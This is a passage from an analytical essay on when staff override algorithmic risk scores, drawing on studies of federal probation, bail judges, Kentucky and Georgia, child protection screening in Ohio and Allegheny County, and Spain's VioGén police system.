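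The AUC does not show whether these people belonged at a higher level. If officers had raised everyone in the group by exactly one level, the order within the group and the AUC would have stayed the same, whether or not anyone deserved the change. A better test is to compare them with people who had the same score and no override. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, did this for 58,524 people from the first 16 months of the same period. The table gives the share with a new arrest within a year.

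| Level by score | Level left unchanged | Raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | |

People whom officers raised to high risk were rearrested at almost exactly the same rate as others with the same score. This was also true for violent offences, where the rate among low-scoring people was 0.6% whether or not officers had raised them to high risk.

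An officer could reply that even a small chance of a terrible crime justifies close supervision. By the threshold in the first section, a 4.2% chance of a new arrest justifies treating someone as high risk if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. For a 0.6% chance of a violent arrest, a miss would have to be more than about 165 times as bad. Some people would accept those ratios, but the same reasoning would then apply to the 17,881 low-scoring people whose level nobody changed, since their risk was the same.

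### Reasons that repeat the score

Cohen and colleagues could classify the written reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Officers could give more than one.

| Reason | Share of discretionary overrides |
|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% |
| Mental health | 14.2% |
| Failure to comply with rules | 12.4% |
| Violent history or tendency | 12.4% |
| History of sex offending | 9.8% |
| Criminal history | 9.6% |
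| New to supervision | 9.5% |
| Electronic or other location monitoring | 8.9% |

Over half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history, non-compliance, employment and friends who commit crimes. Raising a person's level for one of these counts the same fact twice. For example, someone with 7 points, some of them for a drug problem, is at the low/moderate level. Many people at that level have drug problems, and its 10.9% arrest rate already includes them, so the drug problem alone is no reason to expect a higher rate.

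On average, the discretionary overrides made the ranking worse, though officers have a reasonable defence for using them. A questionnaire item may give the same points for a moderate problem as for a very serious one, and many of the justifications described extensive addiction and a failure to seek treatment, which can add information that the score lacks. Since the ranking still got worse, either these details were weaker evidence than officers believed or officers gave them too much weight. A better form would list the answers already in the score next to the rationale box, with a prompt for officers to explain what the new fact adds.

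Another 36% of the discretionary overrides had reasons that belonged under one of the policies, such as mental illness or a sex offence. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers disliked ticking a box and wanted to explain the case in their own words. An auditor who counts overrides by type will therefore overstate how often officers relied on individual judgement.

Override reasons such as location monitoring or collecting fines concern the officer's workload. A person who wears an ankle monitor takes more of an officer's time without necessarily being more dangerous. If the risk level also determines how much staff time a case receives, an officer who needs more time has a motive to raise it, which would make the agency's record of risk inaccurate. Recording risk and workload in separate fields would remove that motive.

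MHS, which publishes another widely used tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), calls counting a factor twice "double dipping". MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* advises assessors to treat the underlying problem rather than raise the score. The LS/CMI manual says overrides should occur in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Could closer supervision explain the result?

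People whom officers raised to a higher level also received closer supervision, which might have prevented crimes. If so, the officers could have been right about the risk, and the low arrest rates would show that supervision reduced it.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rate of new arrests among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the new levels, so the overrides only reshuffled the same cases. This reply fails because both rates describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would match no matter how many crimes supervision had prevented. The relevant comparison is with the number of arrests there would have been without the overrides, which re-sorting the actual arrests cannot show.

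In the 2016 study, officers had 3.1 contacts a month with each low-scoring person raised to high, or with people who knew them, such as employers and relatives. For people who had scored high, the figure was 3.3. Despite this similar supervision, 4.2% of the raised group had a new arrest within a year, compared with 32.0% of those who had scored high. The raised group also received more treatment, mostly for sex offending, but treatment seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

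The objection may still hold in a weaker form, if officers picked people who were slightly riskier than their scores and supervision then offset the difference. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, offer some evidence on how large such an effect of supervision might be. They studied people on parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 leads to standard, high or specialised supervision. To compare similar people, they looked at 8,352 cases with scores next to a cutoff between levels. Where officers had chosen stricter supervision than the score recommended, the share with a new arrest within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the analysis included.

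Assamidanov and Powell treat the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but the officers still chose whom to override. The researchers argue that officers pick riskier people for strict supervision, so the true effect is even larger. Their figures only partly support this. The people under stricter supervision had more prior arrests for violence, an average of 1.32 compared with 0.92 for people whose officers followed the score. But they were also a year older and had fewer felony and drug arrests, which would normally suggest lower risk.

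Even at face value, the Georgia effect is too small to justify the federal overrides. It amounts to roughly 8 to 13% of new arrests. If closer supervision prevented the same share in the federal system, people whom officers raised from moderate to high risk would have had an arrest rate of at most 24% without it, well below the 32% rate among people who scored high.

### The few downward overrides

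The 2020 federal study provides little evidence about downward overrides because officers made so few. The AUC for discretionary overrides combines about 250 downward changes with some 13,000 upward ones, so it would barely change even if every downward override had been right.

The limited evidence on lowering risk levels looks favourable. Officers lowered 175 people to low, about three quarters of them from low/moderate. Within two years, 9.7% of the 175 had a new arrest, compared with 18.7% of all the people with overrides who had scored low/moderate. In the 2016 study, 6.5% of the people lowered from low/moderate to low had a new arrest within a year, compared with 10.9% of those left at low/moderate. But these rates for the lowered groups represent only 17 and four people, and a handful of further arrests would have erased the difference in the 2016 study. Officers rarely lowered a level,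 so they may have done it only in the clearest cases, and looser rules could lead to overrides in less clear cases.

The Georgia study has a larger group of 941 people whom officers supervised more lightly than the score recommended. Their rate of new arrests did not differ significantly from that of similar people whose officers followed the score. Georgia therefore saved staff time without a measurable increase in new arrests. This does not prove that officers predicted well, because the result would have been the same if they had picked the 941 at random and lighter supervision made no difference.

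Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied a Canadian sample of 3,646 people assessed with the LS/CMI and found that most overrides lowered the risk level. The title refers to an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely ignore the prediction. A similar case in probation is a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2020), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, give this as an example of a sound reason to lower a risk level.

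Assessors in Guay and Parent's sample overrode 237 risk levels, lowering 144 and raising 93. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the AUC among these people also fell. This is the best evidence that downward overrides, as well as overcautious upward ones, make prediction worse. The evidence is still weak because the group was small and the AUC covers both directions together, so the 93 increases could have caused most of the fall.

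Outside the United States, the LS/CMI results resemble the American ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied about 26,000 people in Canada, including 1,905 convicted of sex offences. Assessors overrode the risk level in 35% of the sex offence cases and 15% of the others, usually upwards, and the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. MHS describes a later study from Quebec in which 23.5% of 650 overrides lowered the level. It notes that researchers can partly explain why assessors raise levels but still do not know why they lower them.

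Cohen and colleagues nevertheless do not recommend banning overrides. If officers could not override a level, they might enter false answers to get the score they wanted, or supervise low-risk people closely anyway. An override at least records the officer's disagreement, which a false answer would hide while also distorting the score.

### Overrides with an end date

Federal policy told officers to place people with sex offences at the high level during a thorough assessment, then to lower anyone who did not present a serious danger. The high placement was meant to be temporary in most cases. Both federal studies used each person's first assessment, so they do not show how often officers later lowered the level. The policy has since changed, and officers now wait for the background investigation before assigning a level.

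San Luis Obispo County in California handles uncertainty more explicitly. Its probation officers use the LS/CMI, and the county Probation Department's *1.16 LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) distinguishes between standing and temporary overrides. For either kind, the officer emails a supervisor with a justification and a recommended level. A supervisor who agrees enters the change in the case system by choosing a label such as "Override High to Low", and adds a comment with the supporting factors. An asterisk next to the person's level shows later readers that it did not come from the score. A supervisor who refuses must explain why.

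A temporary override lasts at most 90 days. An officer may use it to deal with a particular risk, to stabilise a case, or to gather information on whether to score the person again. The supervisor enters an expiry date, and by then the officer must return the person to the original level, reassess them, or ask for a standing override.

Suppose a low-scoring man has lost his home and stopped attending counselling, and his officer doesn't yet know whether these problems will last. A temporary override gives him closer supervision at once, and the officer must produce either new evidence or a new score at the end of the 90 days. The county applies this idea to people on its lightest form of supervision once that unit has at least four officers. The officer keeps the case for up to 90 days and works on the problem. If records such as a failed counselling course or missed appointments then show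 a need for closer supervision, the officer completes a new LS/CMI before the case moves. The officer discusses a permanent override with the supervisor only if the new score is still low or medium-low.

The county reassesses most people every 12 months, but overrides have no expiry date and the procedure has no rule on whether an override still applies after the new score. Officers may reassess earlier on grounds that include two or more court sanctions for violating probation, a conviction for a new felony or for drink-driving, a lack of progress after six months, and favourable changes such as a documented improvement in attitudes. These triggers are sensible, but officers can choose whether to act on them. After a downward override, a new conviction ought to make reassessment compulsory, because the officer who would have to reopen the decision is often the one who argued for the lower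 level.

The county's policy improves on the federal one in one respect. Officers may cite a serious current offence or past conviction, but the county warns them not to apply this ground to whole categories, such as sex offences. The policy still allows officers to count some facts twice. For example, they may override a score because a person's changeable risk factors have improved while the fixed ones remain high. The LS/CMI already scores changeable factors, so the improvement should have lowered the score before any override.

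### Bail judges who release people against a score

Bail is a better setting for studying lenient decisions because judges often release people whom the score marks as high risk. A bail judge departs from the recommendation attached to the score without changing the score itself. A judge who releases a high-scoring defendant may think the score is wrong, or may believe it and accept the risk. A study of judges' predictions has to separate these cases because the judge disagrees with the prediction only in the first.

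Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. Judges released the defendant in 54% of those cases (roughly 3,300). They also detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release (about 3,800). Staff who prepared the reports could also recommend an override, with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

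The comparison holds the number of releases fixed. Take an invented judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, 13 of whom then miss court or have a new arrest. That is a misconduct rate of 16.25%. The algorithm could also have released 80 people, namely those with the lowest scores. If 11 of them would have done the same, its rate is 13.75%. The difference measures the judge's skill at prediction:

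misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm = 2.5 percentage points

A judge who trusts the score but prefers to release more people will release them in order of their scores, so the difference will be zero. A positive difference means the judge ranked people less accurately than the algorithm did.

The 80 people the algorithm would release include some whom this judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, and Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone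 below that score had been released. Repeating this for each score gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, while the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, was 14.7%. On average, the judges had detained people who were slightly less risky than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

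These figures depend on extending the line correctly. Angelova and colleagues also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants. Even if all of those defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest, the assumption least favourable to the algorithm, 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Because judges might care more about serious crimes than about missed hearings, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), gives the same 90% and 10%.

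The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, although this share is uncertain (its standard error is about 6 percentage points). Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar scores and records, so a limit on the number of overrides would have restrained good and bad judges alike. Years of experience did not distinguish the groups either, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

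The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts outside the score. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or who had an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They detained more low-risk people after a shift in which they saw an unrelated defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence on how the better judges chose their facts suggestive, because the sample had only 62 judges.

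The practical lesson is to track the results of overrides by person, as EU rules already require of banks. A court that assigns cases almost at random could tell its judges how the defendants they released against the score had fared, then require a second opinion from judges whose overrides repeatedly had worse results. It would need several years of cases for each judge, since Angelova and colleagues found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

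There is still a reason to let judges depart from a score when the data are wrong or the case is unusual, as *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues. Child protection workers in Pennsylvania, for instance, disregarded scores that had been calculated wrongly, and statistics about the average judge don't show that they were mistaken to do so.

### Blame and race in Kentucky

Kentucky shows how much overrides depend on the system's default recommendation. Judges there could already see a defendant's risk level when a June 2011 law added a recommendation not to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation, before and after the change. The law also required judges to consider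 the risk level, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases, so Albright had to separate the effect of this requirement from that of the recommendation. The recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

Since the method of prediction had not changed, Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation shares the responsibility, whereas a judge who releases someone against a recommendation bears all of it. This would also help explain why federal probation officers so rarely lower a risk level, since an officer who does so has no recommendation to point to if the person reoffends.

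Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution protected the judges more than the public.

Kentucky law required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article. Yet the median judge overruled the default of release without money bail about two thirds of the time, according to a 2018 American Constitution Society brief. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37. A duty to give a reason does little if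 nobody reviews the reasons, and federal probation, where a supervisor approves each override, had a far lower override rate.

Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The Intercept (2020) reported that the gap concerned moderate-risk defendants in particular. Overrides can therefore lead to unequal results even when the score treats two groups alike. The gap does not prove prejudice in any single case, because two people with the same score can face different charges.

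Georgia's parole figures show a similar pattern. White people made up 43% of the borderline cases in which officers followed the score, but 35% of those in which officers chose stricter supervision. The pattern was the opposite in federal probation, where white people were 35% of everyone assessed but 44% of those with discretionary overrides, almost all of which raised the level.

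## Child protection in Ohio and Allegheny County: limits on overrides and faulty scores

Federal probation officers often moved low-scoring people straight to the top risk level. Ohio's child protection agencies are not allowed to raise a risk level that far unless a written policy calls for it.

Ohio caseworkers record their assessments of families in Ohio SACWIS, the state's child welfare computer system, which calculates a risk level for each family. The help page on overrides has "AI" in its title. The letters almost certainly stand for assessment/investigation, because the contents list of Ohio SACWIS uses headings such as "Specialized Assessment/Investigation". Artificial intelligence plays no part in the override screen, which works as follows:

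1. The caseworker states whether to override the calculated level. "No" disables the other fields and makes the calculated level final. "Yes" opens them and sets the final level to "Intensive", the highest.
2. For a policy override, the caseworker ticks at least one box that explains why the family belongs at Intensive.
3. The caseworker writes a detailed reason of up to 2,000 characters.
4. For a discretionary override, the caseworker selects another final level, which can be only one above or one below the calculated level.

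If a family assessment includes an override, nobody can approve it until the reason for the override is entered. The caseworker can edit the override and its reason until the assessment is approved, after which both become view-only, according to Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*.

Ohio's instructions do not specify who approves a discretionary change. A similar form from North Carolina's health and human services department (NCDHHS) requires a supervisor to approve any such change, which is again limited to one level in either direction. The form's policy overrides set a family's risk level to high for reasons such as a non-accidental injury to an infant or the death of a sibling through abuse or neglect.

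Ohio SACWIS shows the same screen at each case review and semiannual review, and again requires a written reason for an override before anyone can approve the review. A family's override should therefore not last much more than six months without a new justification, whereas a standing override in San Luis Obispo County has no expiry date. ODJFS's *CAPM Assessing Child Safety* (2012), a set of state training slides, also tells caseworkers to reassess safety and risk at each decision point.

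### What a one-level limit can and cannot do

A one-level limit stops a single assessor from moving a family from the top of the scale to the bottom. Ohio measures the change from the calculated level, so small changes cannot add up over several reviews. If it measured from the current level, as NatWest's approval rule did, a caseworker could lower a family by one level in March and another in September.

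The limit says nothing about the quality of the reason, and would have allowed the NatWest manager's poorly supported change from low to medium.

Limiting overrides to one level can also block a correct reduction. Suppose a family scores 7 points on a scale like North Carolina's, where 0 to 2 is low, 3 to 5 is moderate and 6 or more is high. Five of the points come from violence by a father who has since died. If the form asks who lives in the home now, the caseworker should correct the answers and score the family again. But if it counts past incidents regardless of who committed them, the answers are still correct, and the caseworker can lower the family only to moderate, even though the other 2 points alone would put it at low. When a score is too low, a policy override can raise the family from any level to the highest, but neither state's form has an equivalent for lowering a level.

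Counting in levels can also allow a large change in points while barring a smaller one. On North Carolina's scale, which ends at 13 points, a supervisor may approve a change from 13 points to moderate, a drop of at least eight points, but not a change from 6 points to low, a drop of four. An agency could instead allow larger changes if a second, more senior person approves them. That would keep the check on careless changes while still allowing a change in the case of the dead father.

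### A default that supervisors often refuse

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, does not limit how far staff may depart from the score. Its child protection hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, but the county may choose whether to investigate or dismiss most reports. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped staff make that choice.

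Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the first version of the county's scoring software. It used more than 100 facts about each child from county records, including child protection, jail and mental health data. From these it estimated the probability that a judge would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the probability that somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score of any child in the report.

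A placement score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that it was investigated by default. A supervisor could still dismiss the report with a written justification, and the county documented and reviewed these decisions. As in bail, the supervisor overrode a recommendation without changing the score. Staff cannot edit scores by hand, but they can report one that looks wrong, which keeps suspected errors separate from disagreements about what to do.

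Between December 2016 and November 2018, Allegheny County investigated 61% of the mandatory reports, and supervisors overrode the default to investigate in the other 39%. Federal probation officers, by contrast, hardly ever lowered a high risk level.

The county was unhappy with that figure and considered stronger measures. It had reason to worry, because before the tool was introduced, staff had dismissed reports about one in four of the children whom the model would have rated at the highest risk. Among all children at that risk level, nine in ten of those whose reports were dismissed were reported again, and half of those whose reports were investigated went into foster care.

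Staff found many families in need among those with low scores. They investigated 31% of low-scoring reports, and 35% of these investigations led the county to open a case and provide services, compared with 45% for mandatory reports that were investigated. The investigators could not see the score, so it did not influence them. Dismissing every low-scoring report would have missed many of these families. The 35% does not show that the scores were wrong, however, since a family can need help without being likely to lose a child.

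Many of the mandatory reports that supervisors dismissed involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The model rated these children high because of their long history with child protection. Hospital records suggest that the danger was real. Children with a score of 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injury or suicide attempts at a rate of 0.65%, compared with 0.03% for a score of 1. A supervisor who dismisses such a report may accept that the teenager is at risk but doubt that investigating the parents will help. The county suggested finding other kinds of support for these young people. An override form with separate boxes for "the score is wrong" and "the risk is real but this is the wrong response" would show how often supervisors override for each reason.

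### When the score was wrong

A data error gave researchers a rare chance to test overrides. After the tool went live, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, which could leave part of a family's history out of the calculation. Staff had therefore been seeing incorrect scores, most of them close to the correct ones but some far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced, which they recalculated afterwards. They left out reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, some from before the tool was introduced and some from after.

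Staff declined to investigate 34% of all the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. Because the 34% includes the mistaken marks, the gap between correctly and mistakenly marked reports was more than 9 percentage points.

Staff did better still when the score was too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15% in the second. The difference in services matters because it does not depend on the model, whereas the investigation rates show only that staff agreed with the corrected score, which might itself be a poor guide to a child's safety.

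Staff corrected less for scores that were too high. In the highest band, where dismissing a report usually needed a supervisor's approval, they investigated reports with inflated scores noticeably less often than reports with correct scores of the same size. In the lower bands they investigated both at similar rates, so some families probably faced an investigation because of a software fault.

Staff may have relied on other information rather than spotting the errors in the scores. A screener who reads the family's records and listens to the caller will tend to agree with a correct score and disagree with a wrong one, even without looking at it. Among reports that should have been mandatory, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed. Yet De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the share of such reports investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced,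 and they credit the tool. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the tool also made staff more attentive to family history in general, or there were too few badly wrong scores to reveal its effect. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect measure of error, because some of them differed from the original scores only because facts about a family changed after the call.

Either way, the staff could check the score against the county records that the model used, where the missing history was still visible, and against what they had learned on the job before the score was introduced. The agency will gradually lose that knowledge as they leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of how experience affects hotline decisions, urges agencies with high staff turnover to preserve this kind of knowledge when they introduce an algorithm.

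In a county survey, more than 60% of screeners said that a high score rarely or never led them to search the records further. Some had already searched. Others saw no point because the score was based on the same data, but that reasoning holds only while the software is working properly.

Staff could override wrong scores in individual cases, but the fault kept producing them until someone repaired it. Nearly three quarters of the screeners in the survey occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% often did. The county later admitted that its original quality checks had been inadequate, and began building software to flag sharp changes in the incoming data. A sudden cluster of overrides in which staff cite an inaccurate score could serve as a second warning.

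Human judgement also failed in late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and screeners sorted calls by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some of the calls they judged "not serious" turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Unlike with an override, nobody had seen the scores when these calls were set aside, so the children waited.

### Which reasons deserve to win

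Probation officers' overrides generally made predictions worse. Hotline staff had an advantage over them because calls gave staff new information, and they could use the records to fill in data that a broken query had missed.

A wrong input is the best reason to override a score. Correcting the input and rescoring, the usual remedy, would not have helped in Allegheny, because the records were right and the software misread them. In such a case, only an override can protect the family being screened. The screener should also report the fault so that other families do not have to rely on someone noticing it.

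A relevant fact missing from the model's data is also a good reason to override a score, if it is strong enough. When the county investigated the highest-risk children, half entered foster care. If foster care is the measure of danger, such a child has even odds of being in danger before the new fact is considered. Someone who considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless investigation should dismiss the report only if the probability of danger falls below 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The new fact must therefore be at least four times as likely in a safe family as in a dangerous one. Proof that the caller confused two households would easily meet that test, but a parent's politeness on the telephone would not.

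Caseworkers elsewhere often give weaker reasons. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of team discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool. The teams paid attention to very high or low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past or on particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though the researchers found no opposition to algorithms on principle.

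"Too much weight on the past" is a poor reason for overriding the score in a single case. It applies to every family with a long record, and the model's designers chose the weights by checking which facts had predicted harm. If caseworkers are right that the model gives the past too much weight, the county should change the model. "Lack of context" can be a good reason, but only when the caseworker says what the context is, for example that the violent partner in the old reports is now in prison.

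Staff and a risk score can disagree even when both are accurate, because they may be assessing different risks. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how AI projects go wrong before anyone builds them, points out that the Allegheny tool predicts foster care as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while staff consider whether the child is safe now. A child can be safe tonight and still have a high chance of entering care within two years. If a supervisor writes "no immediate danger", that note doesn't address the long-term risk the score predicts, and the reviewer needs to decide which risk the agency wants to act on.

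### Overrides and race

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened to Black and white children in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone. Just before they presented the paper, the county sent them better data, in which fewer children had more than one identity number. They repeated the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The new figures below cover reports that the county was free to dismiss.

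| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap was much smaller when staff made the decisions than it would have been under the tool alone. In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect, as judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

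The comparison may overstate the tool's gap because the hypothetical rule investigates every child the tool rates high. That is 58% of all children, more than staff investigated, and the gap can grow just because more children are investigated. The same data allow a rough check. If the county had investigated only the children marked as mandatory, 26% of the total, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The real number of investigations lies between these two rules, so at equal numbers the tool's gap would probably lie between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still larger than the 7.1 points under staff.

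The new data also overturned the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. In the original paper, the tool was correct for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. After the correction, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that staff do not try to predict foster care, so it is unfair to judge them on how well they predict it.

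Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), by contrast, states in a review of research that the tool reduces racial disparities. The review relies partly on a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the last two of whom helped to design the tool. The researchers found that among the highest-risk reports the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, where access to the score also reduced the racial gap in investigations, in this case among low-scoring children.

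Both sides can be right, because they make different comparisons. The county compares children with similar scores before and after it introduced the tool. Cheng and colleagues compare all Black children with all white children, under staff decisions and under the tool's. Black children have higher scores on average, so a gap between the two groups would remain even if staff treated children with the same score alike.

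Whether that remaining gap is unfair depends on what the scores measure. An override that closes the gap leaves some Black children unprotected if their higher scores reflect greater danger, but it corrects a bias if the scores reflect how often people report Black families. The county has evidence for both views. Its scores are higher for children who later go to hospital with injuries, but it dropped the prediction of new reports from the second version of the tool, partly because reporting is the most racially uneven step in the process.

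Most of the staff did not set out to reduce the gap. According to a blog summary of the study by the research lab GroupLens (2022), most called the reduction a side effect of looking at each family's situation as a whole. One said that somebody's prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". That is open to doubt as a general claim, because old convictions can still have some predictive value. The reason would be stronger if paired with a current fact, such as a clean drug test.

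### The tool after the studies

The second version, which replaced the first in November 2018, predicts only foster care. It ranks children better, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.70. It also introduced a default to dismiss low-scoring reports unless a supervisor decides otherwise. At first, this default covered reports scoring below 11 in which every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024, it covered reports scoring up to 12 in which every child was at least seven. The default to investigate still applied to reports scoring 18 or higher with a child under 16, and supervisors still regularly overrode both defaults.

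Upward overrides matter more because the lenient default covers more cases. A supervisor who wants to investigate a family with a score of 12 and a seven-year-old child now has to override the recommendation, and the Kentucky results suggest that some people will hesitate to do so.

Outside the county, the main dispute has been about disability. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities, after several civil rights complaints. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that one complaint was made on behalf of a couple called Hackney, and that similar claims for two other families involved mental health conditions and addiction. The second version of the tool had already dropped most mental health and addiction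 records, though the county said this was because the data had changed too much over time.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that the tool has no mechanism for amending past data, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. The county deletes old reports from its system after set periods, which start at one year and 120 days for unfounded ones. Until then, a parent who knows that a record is false depends on a screener noticing the error. Letting parents see and dispute the records behind a score would allow the people most likely to know the truth to correct mistakes.

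The county still uses the tool, and its Department of Human Services describes it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as a support for professional judgement. In 2024 the county planned to give each screener feedback on when their overrides improved or weakened decisions. That feedback can draw on investigators' findings when staff investigate a family against the score. If staff dismiss the report instead, the county learns what happened only if someone reports the child again or the child appears in other records, such as a hospital's.

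## Police risk levels in Spain and immigration recommendations in Britain: rules that favour one direction

Spanish police may raise but not lower the risk level that their software, VioGén, gives a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County may depart from a score in either direction. Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and it covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The current rules are in the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), which reports more than 831,500 women and over 7.1 million assessments since the system began.

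### How the police score the danger

Police in Spain use two forms, known by their Spanish initials as the VPR and the VPER. The VPR scores the risk of another attack when a woman reports violence. An officer, not the woman herself, must fill it in before she leaves the station, and should compare her account with documents and with what witnesses and relatives say. The VPER measures how the risk changes while the case stays open.

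*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, explains the scoring. The 2019 version of the VPR had 35 indicators, including threats, weapons and jealousy. The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those present. In the version before the 2019 one, a total above about 9.4 points meant low risk, above 21.9 medium, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. A fact adds points only if an officer records it, so a hurried interview will tend to make the score too low.

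The designers wanted few dangerous cases to be given the lowest risk level. They also set the cut-offs between levels to match the resources available for protection, so a woman's level partly reflects how many women the police can protect.

Each level adds compulsory measures to those of the levels below it. The last column shows how soon police must complete the next VPER if nothing happens in the meantime.

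| Level | Main protection | Next VPER within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency contacts, safety advice, calls or visits | 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional checks at home, work and the children's school | 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person, intensive control of the man | 72 hours |

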